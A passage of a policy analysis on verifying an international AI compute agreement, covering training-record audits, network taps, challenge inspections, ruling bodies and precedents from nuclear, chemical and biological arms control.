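| Re-running samples | That the sampled records are genuine | Work outside the records | Little, if sealed computers do it | Tamper with the recording equipment |
| Guided visit | That the building matches its description | Past activity, rooms not shown | Layout and equipment | Rearrange the site beforehand |
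| Full inspection | Most facts about the site | Other sites | Potentially everything there | Remove the evidence in time |

A bare denial should hardly change the accuser's mind, because a guilty state would issue one too. An explanation is more useful if outsiders can check it. In 1997 Russia backed up its denial by describing what its technicians had been doing on Novaya Zemlya, and the description fitted the activity in the satellite photographs. A state that says a suspicious building is a bitcoin mine could name the accounts that receive the mine's earnings. Bitcoin payments are public, so the accuser could compare the earnings with the building's electricity use. A violator could pass off another mine's earnings as its own, but it would then have to hide that mine.

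Documents and inventories alone can clear a small site. At full capacity and 16-bit precision, 3,000 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^25 operations in a year, so a site with only that many could not have passed the model agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its first year. A site with 30,000 could have, so the accused state has to show what the chips were doing instead.

### Training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to document what chips have computed. Each AI chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and sign it with a code that only that chip can produce. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would use a directory of chips to choose which machines to sample. They could then pick a snapshot, ask for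 the transcript of the run it came from, and repeat part of the training to see whether they get the same result. A snapshot that fits no declared run would be strong evidence of a hidden one.

A dishonest state could hand over a false transcript. For example, a state whose run took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP could present the half-trained model as the starting point and report only the second half, 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just inside the limit. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed tests to catch false transcripts. To prevent a state from leaving out the beginning of a run, they would have the developer commit in advance to a random number that fixes the order of the data and the model's starting parameters, which a half-trained model would not match.

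The state could also fabricate the saved copies. Inspectors can test for this because a model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage gradually fades. They can test each saved copy on a small sample of the training data and check that the improvement appears when the state claims the model trained on that data. If part of the transcript still looks suspicious, they can repeat that part of the training. Small irregularities in the hardware prevent an exact match, so they check that the difference between the repeated and reported results is small compared with how far the parameters moved.

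An accused state may also want to exaggerate a lawful run, since it doesn't have to explain any hours that run accounts for. It might claim that the model trained on data it never saw. To check, inspectors measure how much the model's predictions improved on unseen texts and set a cut-off that 10% of those texts fall below. They then find the share of the claimed training data that falls below the cut-off and divide it by 10%, which gives an upper estimate of the share skipped. Suppose that 1% of the texts the model really trained on fall below the cut-off. If the developer skipped 30% of the claimed data, the share below the cut-off would be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%, and the estimate would be 37%. If it skipped none, the estimate would be 10%.

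In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of fakes, including all the attacks known from earlier research, and they can use as little as 1.3% of the original run's computation. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that the methods are provably secure, and they tested them on small models such as GPT-2. The memory effect became clearer as models grew from 70 million to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but DeepSeek-V3 is almost 700 times larger than the largest of these. The tests also assume that inspectors may see the model and its data and will keep them secret, and rival governments are unlikely to trust each other that much.

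### Network taps and recomputation

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design in which the accuser never sees the data. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and send the copy to a network tap, a simple device that calculates a hash of each chunk of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The accused state keeps the traffic itself but can't substitute other data later, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.

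The other side can pick hashes at random at any later date. The accused must then feed the matching data into a secure environment on its own premises. The environment contains at least three separate computer systems, including one the accused trusts, one the accuser trusts and one supplied by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation that supposedly produced the data and checks whether that computation was allowed. The systems release a result only if their findings match, and if there is no problem, the result can contain only the list of hashes they checked.

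Recomputing samples of the declared work could resolve the ambiguity that electricity readings leave. If the samples show that answering customers' requests took up nearly all the chips' capacity, too little was left for a hidden run. Checking a declared training run this way is harder because the standard design taps the links to the outside, while chips in training mostly exchange results over much faster internal networks. Inspectors would have to treat the whole training cluster as one monitored unit or use taps that sample the internal traffic.

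Random checks work well at a known site because a hidden run would make up a large share of its work. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of capacity performs about 1.25 × 10^27 operations a year, so a run of 10^26 operations would be 8% of that year's total. By the same arithmetic as for the chip register, 36 checks reduce the chance of missing the run to 5%, if each sample covers an equal amount of computation and every false record fails its check. For an accused state with a million H100-equivalents, the run would be 0.8% of the total, and it would take about 370 checks to reach the same 5%.

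Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. Some parts are in commercial use. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and record network traffic. Others are prototypes, such as a program that reproduces a small model's arithmetic exactly on different hardware. Engineers still have to find out whether the taps can handle the internal networks, whether the combined system withstands attack, and how to stop operators from smuggling data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

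Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. An agreement would still have to require the taps from the start, because an accused state could not produce hashes for any period before the taps were installed.

The accused state also has to store the traffic. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model. But the data may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers opt out of storage, so an innocent operator might have no traffic to show. One remedy they list is to store data only briefly, perhaps for days, which is too short for a dispute because the accuser may need weeks to notice a signal. They also suggest that the other side choose a small random sample of hashes and that the operator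 then keep the corresponding data, which would suit a dispute better.

### When a sample fails the check

Under Cankaya's design, an accused state that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the data match the hash but recomputing the work gives a different result, the state may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. A disagreement between the computer systems also triggers an investigation.

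Cankaya accepts that screening millions of computations a day will produce false alarms, and that a mismatch does not show whether somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made an error. The system won't deter cheating if the accused can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the accuser treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to find the usual causes of false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The paper leaves open what those investigations would involve, so it does not show how to tell the two apart.

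Testing beforehand would still help a great deal. Suppose it shows that 0.1% of an innocent state's samples fail for technical reasons. In 370 checks, that state has a 31% chance of at least one failure, so a single failure is weak evidence. With ten times as many checks, it would have about four failures on average. The state in the example above, whose hidden run was 0.8% of its computation, would have more than 30.

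The accused state would also struggle to blame repeated failures on cosmic rays, which can cause random memory errors. Baker and colleagues cite studies that put the rate of such errors at no more than about 30 per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have at most about 26 errors a year, and a few hundred random samples would almost never include one.

### Visits and interviews

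A visit can settle physical questions, such as whether a building holds as many chips as the inventory lists. It can also go badly for the host, as the congressional visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar did. The host of a guided visit chooses the date and the rooms, so the visit is more convincing if the guests may choose some of the racks to open. In a full inspection, the host makes few of these choices.

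The accused state can also let outsiders interview its engineers. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but it is unclear how well they work because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. Interviewing engineers separately about details such as when a run started and why it stopped would at least make a false story harder to coordinate.

### Records cannot rule out other chips

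The accused state can only offer evidence about chips and buildings that it has chosen to disclose or that the accuser has already found. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one. They add that even if a state gives a credible account of what one team has worked on, it can hardly show that no other team exists.

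How well the accused state can answer therefore depends heavily on how specific the accusation is. The state may be able to use meter readings or recomputed samples to prove that a particular building did not host a run of 10^26 FLOP between March and June, but it cannot prove that no such run took place anywhere in the country.

The accused can answer the broader accusation only by reducing the number of unexplained chips. Harack and colleagues point out that the supply of computing power is finite, so the more of it the accused accounts for, the less is left for forbidden work. About 8,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of capacity can reach the threshold in a year. A state known to own 100,000 would have to account for 92% of them to rule out a year-long run on the rest, and a state with a million would have to account for 99.2%. These percentages leave out uncounted chips from a secret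 factory or smugglers, and any chips the accused rents abroad. Only manufacturers' records, other governments and the accuser's own intelligence can reduce the doubt about those chips.

An innocent state could therefore cooperate fully and remain under suspicion. To keep an accuser from exploiting this, the agreement could specify what share of its chips a state must account for. Once the state has done so, the accuser would need new evidence to ask any further questions.

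### What a finished run leaves behind

A nuclear test leaves behind a cavity, damaged rock and short-lived radioactive gas. Their absence can also help clear an innocent state, which can invite inspectors to search the suspected site.

A finished training run leaves a model, logs and people who worked on it. Inspectors who find no model at a site learn very little, because, as Shavit notes, anyone who holds the finished parameters can copy them without detection. At 8-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 0.7 terabytes and would fit on a 2-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90.

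The same problem affects a state that admits a violation and wants to put it right. The Soviet Union could dismantle its radar where American satellites could see it, but a government that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy elsewhere. Cankaya describes a way to show that a particular machine no longer holds the model. Inspectors fill the machine's memory with random data, then request random pieces back and time the replies. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives, but it would not detect a copy stored elsewhere.

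The accused state can erase logs as easily as the model. If the agreement requires it to keep them, the accuser can at least prove a violation when they are missing. The state cannot delete its engineers' memories, but their testimony is more useful to the accuser than to an innocent state, because one engineer's confession is more convincing than many engineers repeating their government's denial.

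### When refusal is evidence

The accused state may refuse to disclose anything. Shavit would treat this as "an indication of guilt". Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation has a precedent for presuming a violation when a state does not cooperate. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule is safer because other governments can respond to the refusal without claiming to know what is inside the suspected site.

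Innocent states also have commercial and military secrets to protect, and armed forces may not want a rival to know even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus and help foreign powers attack his regime. A state could have the same motive without having any forbidden weapons. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

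If the accused state refuses an inspection, what it offers instead can help show whether it is guilty. In the earlier example, 90% of guilty states and 50% of innocent ones refused. Suppose that 60% of the innocent states that refuse offer a substitute that would be risky for a violator, such as recomputing random samples in a sealed room, and that only 10% of the guilty ones do. A refusal with such an offer has a likelihood ratio of (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.3, which would lower an accuser's estimate of the probability of guilt from 20% to 7%. A refusal without one has a ratio of (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.4), or about 4, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. The percentages are invented, and the offer only counts if the accused carries it out.

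The accused state can also offer to switch off the suspected clusters during an investigation, which would cost it money but not require it to reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the accuser could demand such a shutdown in extreme cases. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, leaving 10,000 chips idle for five days would cost $2.4 million. Thermal satellites might be able to confirm the shutdown, which would interrupt any training run at that site but not show whether there had been one.

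The accused state's silence is weaker evidence of guilt in the first few days, when its officials may still be arguing over what they can declassify. Silence is harder to excuse after the accuser has narrowed its question and offered to let a neutral body read the answer.

### Counter-accusations and apologies

An accused government may reply with accusations or questions of its own, as Moscow did over the Krasnoyarsk radar and Navalny's poisoning. Guilty and innocent governments both have reason to change the subject, so a counter-accusation is weak evidence of guilt or innocence. It may still deserve an answer, as the Soviet complaint about the Minuteman shelters did. An agreement could give each accusation its own deadline, so that a new one does not delay the answer to an earlier one. The accused could also propose that both sides open comparable sites on the same terms, which the accuser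 would find awkward to refuse.

The accused state may also demand an apology, immediately or once the evidence has cleared it. An innocent state has a reasonable claim, since it may have shut down a data centre or exposed commercial secrets to answer a mistaken charge. Having to apologise for mistakes might make accusers more careful, but it could also make them slower to withdraw a charge. The CIA defended its first alert even as it conceded the Kara Sea case, and it might have conceded even later if it had owed Russia a public apology.

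A standard notice that the accused has answered the question, with no finding of fault on either side, would make it easier for the accuser to withdraw the accusation. The accuser could also pay for any shutdown it had demanded. Keeping the dispute private helps too, as it did when the United States closed the silo question in the Standing Consultative Commission.

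## Inspection on demand and who gives the ruling

An accuser dissatisfied with the reply can ask for inspectors. Existing treaties differ sharply on who can stop an inspection. None offers a dependable way to enforce a ruling against a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as the United States or China.

### An inspection under the test ban

The CTBT sets out the inspection procedure almost hour by hour, but nobody can use it until the treaty is in force. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the accuser must give the event's time and coordinates with their margins of error, a map of the area to search, and all the data behind the request. The data may come from the treaty's network, the accuser's national technical means, or both.

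The director-general passes the request to the accused within six hours, and the accused has 72 hours to explain. The Executive Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, and an inspection needs votes from at least 30 of its 51 members. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by opposing it or abstaining. The accuser and the accused may join the debate but not the vote.

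If the Council approves, a team of up to 40 people reaches the country within six days of the request and starts work within three more days. None of them are from the accuser or the accused. The team may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across. It begins with the methods that disturb the host least, such as photography, radiation measurements and listening for aftershocks. Within 25 days of the approval it reports to the Council, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it. The team may then use ground-penetrating radar and seismic surveys to look for a buried cavity. Drilling needs a separate vote. The inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more.

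The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events at Lop Nur in June 2020 are nearly 60 kilometres apart, so the limits on area would have prevented one inspection from covering both. A state doesn't have to accept two inspections at once, so the accuser would have had to choose one location and perhaps wait months to search the other.

The host also has the right to managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question. The host may cover up equipment, limit measurements to checking whether a relevant substance is present, and close off sensitive areas. It makes the final decision on where inspectors go, but where it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

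These rules suit a search for a hole in the ground but would be nearly useless at a data centre. Most buildings stay closed until the inspection has passed its 25-day review, which can be 32 days after the request. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could start a run on the day of the request and reach the model agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP three days before inspectors could enter.

### A council that can only stop an inspection

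Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, and members may stop the inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

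This is a much stronger right than the test ban's, but no state had used it in the convention's first 24 years, to 2021. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, suggest several reasons. A request is an open accusation, and some governments see it as a last resort. It would also force votes in an organisation that prefers consensus, and it carries an implied threat of sanctions.

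Governments have disagreed about the "last resort" idea from the start. At the 2003 review conference, Britain said it would not wait for consultations if its concerns were urgent, while China and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted inspections to come only after other steps. Mathews, who had worked on the convention for 20 years, notes that the text clearly allows a request without prior consultation. The conference could not agree, so it repeated the text. Inspectors had held several practice inspections by then, so a lack of preparation does not explain the lack of requests.

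In serious cases, states found substitutes. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain openly accused Russia but asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, only for technical help in identifying the poison. After reports of new chemical attacks in Syria in 2014, the OPCW's director-general negotiated a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government. Such missions can begin without a formal charge, but they depend on the host's cooperation, and Trapp and Tang report that Syria's fell short.

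An accuser also takes a risk by asking for an inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will say they cleared it, even if it removed the evidence the night before. Copying the convention's voting rule into an AI agreement would not remove that risk or make a request less insulting. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged the convention's members to establish a precedent for challenge inspections. An AI agreement could set that precedent in its first year by requiring each party to request a few inspections annually, so that a request would no longer be an accusation.

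### The draft AI treaty's version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the decision to a council of 15. The Security Council's five permanent members have seats, and the other ten members are elected. Approval requires a majority, and no member has a veto.

| | CTBT | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection goes ahead if | 30 of 51 vote for it | Fewer than 31 of 41 vote against it | 8 of 15 vote for it |
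| Time to vote | 96 hours | 12 hours | No deadline |
| Accuser and accused vote? | No | No | Nothing bars them |
| Access | Team arrives within 6 days of the request | At least 12 hours' notice of arrival | Within 24 hours of the agency's call |
| Inspectors | No nationals of either side | Chosen by the director-general | Approved by both sides |
| Protection against abuse | Accuser may have to pay costs, or lose its right to request inspections or its council seat | Accuser may have to pay costs | At most 20 inspections a year in one country |

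The 24-hour rule is less strict than it looks, because the clock starts only when the agency calls for the inspection, and the council has no deadline for its vote. The requirement that both sides approve the inspectors could also give the accused a veto in practice. The draft has the agency keep lists of approved inspectors, but it doesn't forbid a state to remove names after an inspection is requested. The test ban prevents this by letting a state object to inspectors only in advance and requiring it to accept the team once it has notice of an inspection.

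The limit of 20 inspections a year is low for a search that flags 51 buildings, as in the earlier example, because a random 20 would have only a 39% chance of including the one with the hidden run. Inspecting a run split across 20 small sites would use up the whole allowance even if the accuser knew where they all were. The council can raise the limit by majority vote, and probably should for small unmonitored sites, where a visit need take only a few hours.

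### What inspectors would look for at a data centre

The draft doesn't list what inspectors should check. The obvious first step is to read the identifiers stored in randomly chosen chips and compare them with the register. If one chip in ten were unregistered, checking 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also trace the cables to see which chips could have worked together. They would want the electricity records, the logs of which jobs ran on which machines, the saved copies of any model, and private interviews with the engineers.

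Much of this evidence could be gone by the time inspectors arrived. An operator can stop a training run and load a chatbot onto the same chips almost at once. At one gigabyte per second, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 to a portable drive would take about 12 minutes, and copying the logs, which are smaller, would take less. The operator could then delete the originals.

Chips take longer to move. Ten thousand of them, at eight per server, fill 1,250 servers. If two people need half an hour to disconnect and load one server, 50 people could empty the building in about 25 hours. Under the draft treaty, that is slightly too long to finish before inspectors get in, provided the council votes in secret and the accused learns of the inspection only when the agency asks for access. Under the test ban's timetable, the accused would have days to spare. Even so, the substation, the cooling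 equipment and the utility's meter readings would remain, and satellites might see the lorries.

The draft allows officials to watch the site during the 24 hours and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. This is a good idea, but the officials would have to arrive before the lorries left. One solution is to station them there permanently. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A few dozen inspectors could cover the largest declared data centres this way, but none could be stationed in advance at a secret site.

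The only reliable protection for the data is a record that the accused cannot alter later, such as the hashes from Cankaya's network taps. Without one, inspectors would mostly learn what the site could have done.

### Inspections without an accuser

The Votkinsk example comes from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and concluded that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation.

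Their reason is that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, which had Russia's backing, is an example. But Britain openly accused Russia itself over Salisbury, so starting a formal procedure against a protected state seems to be harder than accusing it. An automatic trigger would still help, because nobody would have to request the inspection. Chemical weapons inspectors have no such power at present. The OPCW (2025) told its members that its secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation". Under the draft AI treaty, the council may act on an analysis by the agency's own staff, but a majority still has to vote for the inspection.

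The main objection is that automatic triggers would multiply false alarms. Suppose the agency checks 1,000 data centres every day, and each innocent site has a 0.1% chance of looking anomalous on any given day. That produces 365 false alarms a year. If each takes ten inspectors a week to investigate, the false alarms would occupy 70 inspectors all year, and the OPCW has only about 100. A country with 400 of the sites would face 146 inspections a year, seven times the draft treaty's limit. After a year, governments would no longer take even a real alarm seriously.

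Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work. A trigger could first lead to a demand for records, and then to an inspection only if the records failed to explain the anomaly. If records explained 19 out of 20 alarms, about 18 false alarms a year would lead to inspections worldwide, which is manageable. But a violator could study the same rules and keep its power use just below the trigger, so some random inspections would still be necessary.

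A trigger also can't force a great power to admit inspectors. But if the accused refused, it would be breaking a rule that applied to everyone, and could not claim to be resisting a rival's fishing expedition.

### Who could rule

Inspectors report facts, which will often be incomplete. The table compares the bodies that could decide whether a violation occurred, assuming the accused state holds a Security Council veto.

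| Who rules | Can the accused block the ruling? | What the ruling can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the treaty's members | Only with enough votes | Loss of treaty rights, calls for sanctions |
| Technical panel | No, but it can deny access | A finding of fact |
| UN Security Council | Yes | Binding sanctions, authorised force |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, by refusing consent | A binding judgment |
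| Arbitrators | Yes, unless it consented in advance | Whatever the parties agreed |
| Each state for itself | No | That state's own sanctions, withdrawal or force |

A political council usually gives the ruling. The test ban's council reviews the inspectors' report and needs a two-thirds majority, 34 of 51, for decisions of substance, so finding a violation is harder than ordering an inspection. Under the draft AI treaty, eight of 15 votes are enough for either. A veto-holding accused state could lose both votes, but its allies and trading partners would also vote, and they might do so for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

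Technical panels are better placed to judge evidence. In 2020, OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the organisation's technical staff had formally charged a member. But Russia's representative argued that any attempt to identify violators went beyond the convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). An AI agreement could remove that argument by giving its panel an explicit mandate to name the violator.

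The convention's members nevertheless responded to the finding by suspending Syria's voting rights, a step Russia could not veto. They restored those rights only in July 2026, after the accused government had fallen, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Losing its vote had not brought that government back into compliance, and the same penalty would hardly trouble a state that was close to building a far more powerful AI model than its rivals had.

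A great power can also weaken a technical body by withholding its contributions. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and its new director-general warned that it might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure and need more expensive staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. A charge on chips could replace some of the governments' contributions. About €4 a year for each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips would raise as much as the OPCW's whole budget.

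The Security Council has the strongest powers but is the least useful here, because a permanent member can veto action against itself. The Council can act on a state that a permanent member protects if that member agrees, as it did in 2015 when it unanimously set up an inquiry into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. A permanent member making the accusation may also fail to get an inquiry, as Russia did in 2022 when it sought one into alleged biological weapons work in Ukraine.

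The International Court of Justice would give a more carefully reasoned ruling, but under the test ban, disputes go there only by mutual consent. If one side refuses, the treaty's council can still ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, provided the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, authorises the request. Such an opinion could settle, for instance, whether a run split across three countries counts as one run, but it would not bind the accused. The Court is also slow, as the Corfu case showed, and has more expertise in law than in analysing chip logs.

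Arbitrators could rule faster if the parties appointed them when they signed the agreement. Each side might name two specialists, and the four could choose a chair. The accused could still ignore the ruling, but it could no longer delay the case by refusing to appoint anyone.

If none of these bodies can rule, each state judges for itself, as the United States did over Lop Nur, and an accuser's own ruling will persuade few beyond its allies. This can lead to calls for military action. FDD (2026), a memo from an American advocacy group, suggests that Israel consider joining the chemical convention to press its case against Iran at the OPCW, and adds that Washington and Jerusalem may ultimately need to strike Iran's chemical weapons assets.

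The most workable arrangement for an AI agreement is probably a standing technical panel that publishes a finding of fact within a fixed number of days, and a political council that decides only on the consequences. An accused state with a veto could defy both, but it could not prevent the finding, which would give other governments a better basis for their own sanctions than the accuser's word.

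### Remedies, and the clause on force

If the draft AI treaty's council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the violating state's AI work, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. Giving up chips is the most useful measure because it reduces what the state can do next. All of these measures depend on the violator's cooperation or on other states' willingness to make some sacrifice.

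The council can also recommend Protective Actions, which include sabotage, air strikes and seizing chips. A state may take them against members or non-members without the council's approval. The draft makes force a last resort and forbids annexation, regime change and wider military aims. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate. If the council later decides that the action was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can impose the same remedies on the attacker.

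The drafters argue that a threatened state will use force whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the limits on that force. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also consider deterrence essential, because some government may wrongly believe that superintelligence would be good for it, and only the prospect of losing its data centres could dissuade it. If they are right that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, a rule requiring states to wait for the Security Council would be reckless.

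The clause is weak because, unlike Iran and Iraq in those precedents, China, Russia and the United States could answer with nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate is unlikely to hold after the bombing of a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The clause would therefore deter mainly weaker states, which have fewer of the chips a large run needs.

The clause's legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from either. A non-member also has never agreed to the clause.

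A strike may also come too late. If the run is over, the attacker can destroy the chips, but the model may already be on a drive in another city. If the run is still going, a strike would stop it at that site, but the violator would probably build its next data centre underground.

The threat of force could also make inspections harder. An inspector's report on a data centre describes its layout, power supply and cooling, which a military planner would want to know. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared their findings would help an attacker. An agreement that kept the clause would at least need to forbid states from using inspection data to choose targets, and the accused would have to believe that those states would comply.

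## Disputes without inspectors: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A member that suspects another can call a meeting or complain to the UN Security Council. Members have taken two accusations through these procedures, and neither ended in a finding. Nobody used the procedures for a third accusation, over a Soviet anthrax leak, which was true.

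### Articles V and VI

Under Article V, the members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises under the convention. The article gives no procedure, so the members added one at their review conferences, which they hold about every five years. According to UN Library Geneva, in 1980 they gave every member the right to call a consultative meeting open to all, and in 1991 they required an informal planning meeting within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60. About 49,000 H100-equivalents could reach the model agreement's threshold in those 60 days.

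The request goes to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which administer the treaty's formalities. An accused member should give a "specific and timely response", according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), but it has no fixed deadline. The meeting can ask UN bodies for technical help, but it can't send anyone into a laboratory.

Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council and submit "all possible evidence" for the charge. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. They have never agreed on who would investigate or how, as Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) explains.

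### Cuba's complaint about a crop pest

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying plane flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. The US State Department was sending it on to Colombia to destroy drug crops. Cuba (1997) alleged in a complaint to the UN secretary-general that an airliner's crew had seen the plane apparently spraying about seven times. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect new to the island that damages vegetables.

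The infestation was real, and EPPO's *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a notice from a European plant-health organisation, reported that it affected 9,000 hectares of fruit and vegetables. But another EPPO notice listed the pest as newly recorded on Montserrat, so it may well have been spreading through the Caribbean on its own.

The United States replied that its pilot had seen the airliner below and switched on a smoke generator to mark the plane's position. It also said that such planes carried extra fuel in the spray tank on long flights. Rodríguez Parrilla (1997), in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, disputed both points. The pilot had never mentioned the airliner to the air traffic controller, and Cuba had the radio recordings. The main tanks held fuel for six and a half hours, and the flight took five and a half. These objections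 are fair, but they don't show that the plane released live insects.

Cuba asked for a formal meeting on 30 June 1997, and it opened in Geneva 56 days later. Each side had 30 minutes to argue its case, followed by a further statement. Cuba asked for an investigation, the United States objected, and the meeting took no action. According to a news report reproduced by FAS, the meeting's British chairman, Ian Soutar, said that both the flight and the infestation were clear, but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them.

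The members disagreed on whether they had finished. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997) records that some thought questions remained, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. They agreed to accept written comments until 27 September, and about a dozen states sent some. According to the journalist Tamayo, eight Western states found the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam could not draw definite conclusions. On 15 December, almost 14 months after the flight, Soutar wrote to all members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He blamed the technical complexity and the passage of time.

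The Trench notes that nobody compared the insects' genes with those of other Caribbean populations, and that Cuba did not challenge the United States to show that the plane's equipment could not disperse insects or their eggs. Either test could have given much stronger evidence about the accusation than further statements could, and neither required access to a military secret. A body that hears AI disputes should therefore have the power to order tests itself. Even without these tests, the meeting calmed the dispute, and Cuba did not pursue it further.

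### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Under a 2005 agreement, the US Defense Department paid for work on dangerous pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia had complained about such programmes for years. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it said captured documents revealed a weapons programme, and President Putin cited the supposed weapons as a reason for the war.

Russia requested a formal meeting on 29 June. The table lists three of its main charges, from the Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022), and the American replies, from Quinn's *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (2022).

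| Subject | Russia's charge | The American reply |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The Pentagon financed work at 30 laboratories, some of it near Russia | The aim was to stop weapons materials and skills from spreading, and Russia took part in similar work until 2014 |
| Birds | Research projects studied migrating birds as carriers of dangerous diseases | The projects collected data on bird diseases, as part of an effort the World Health Organization encouraged |
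| A patent | A US patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes shows that the device exists | A patent gives no permission to build anything, and Russia has issued similar ones |

Russia's argument about the patent is wrong, because an inventor has to describe a device to patent it but doesn't have to build one. Russia also pointed to 422 containers of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Odessa. These are very weak evidence of a weapons program, because the institute's job was to study such diseases and it would probably have held large stocks whether or not anyone was making weapons.

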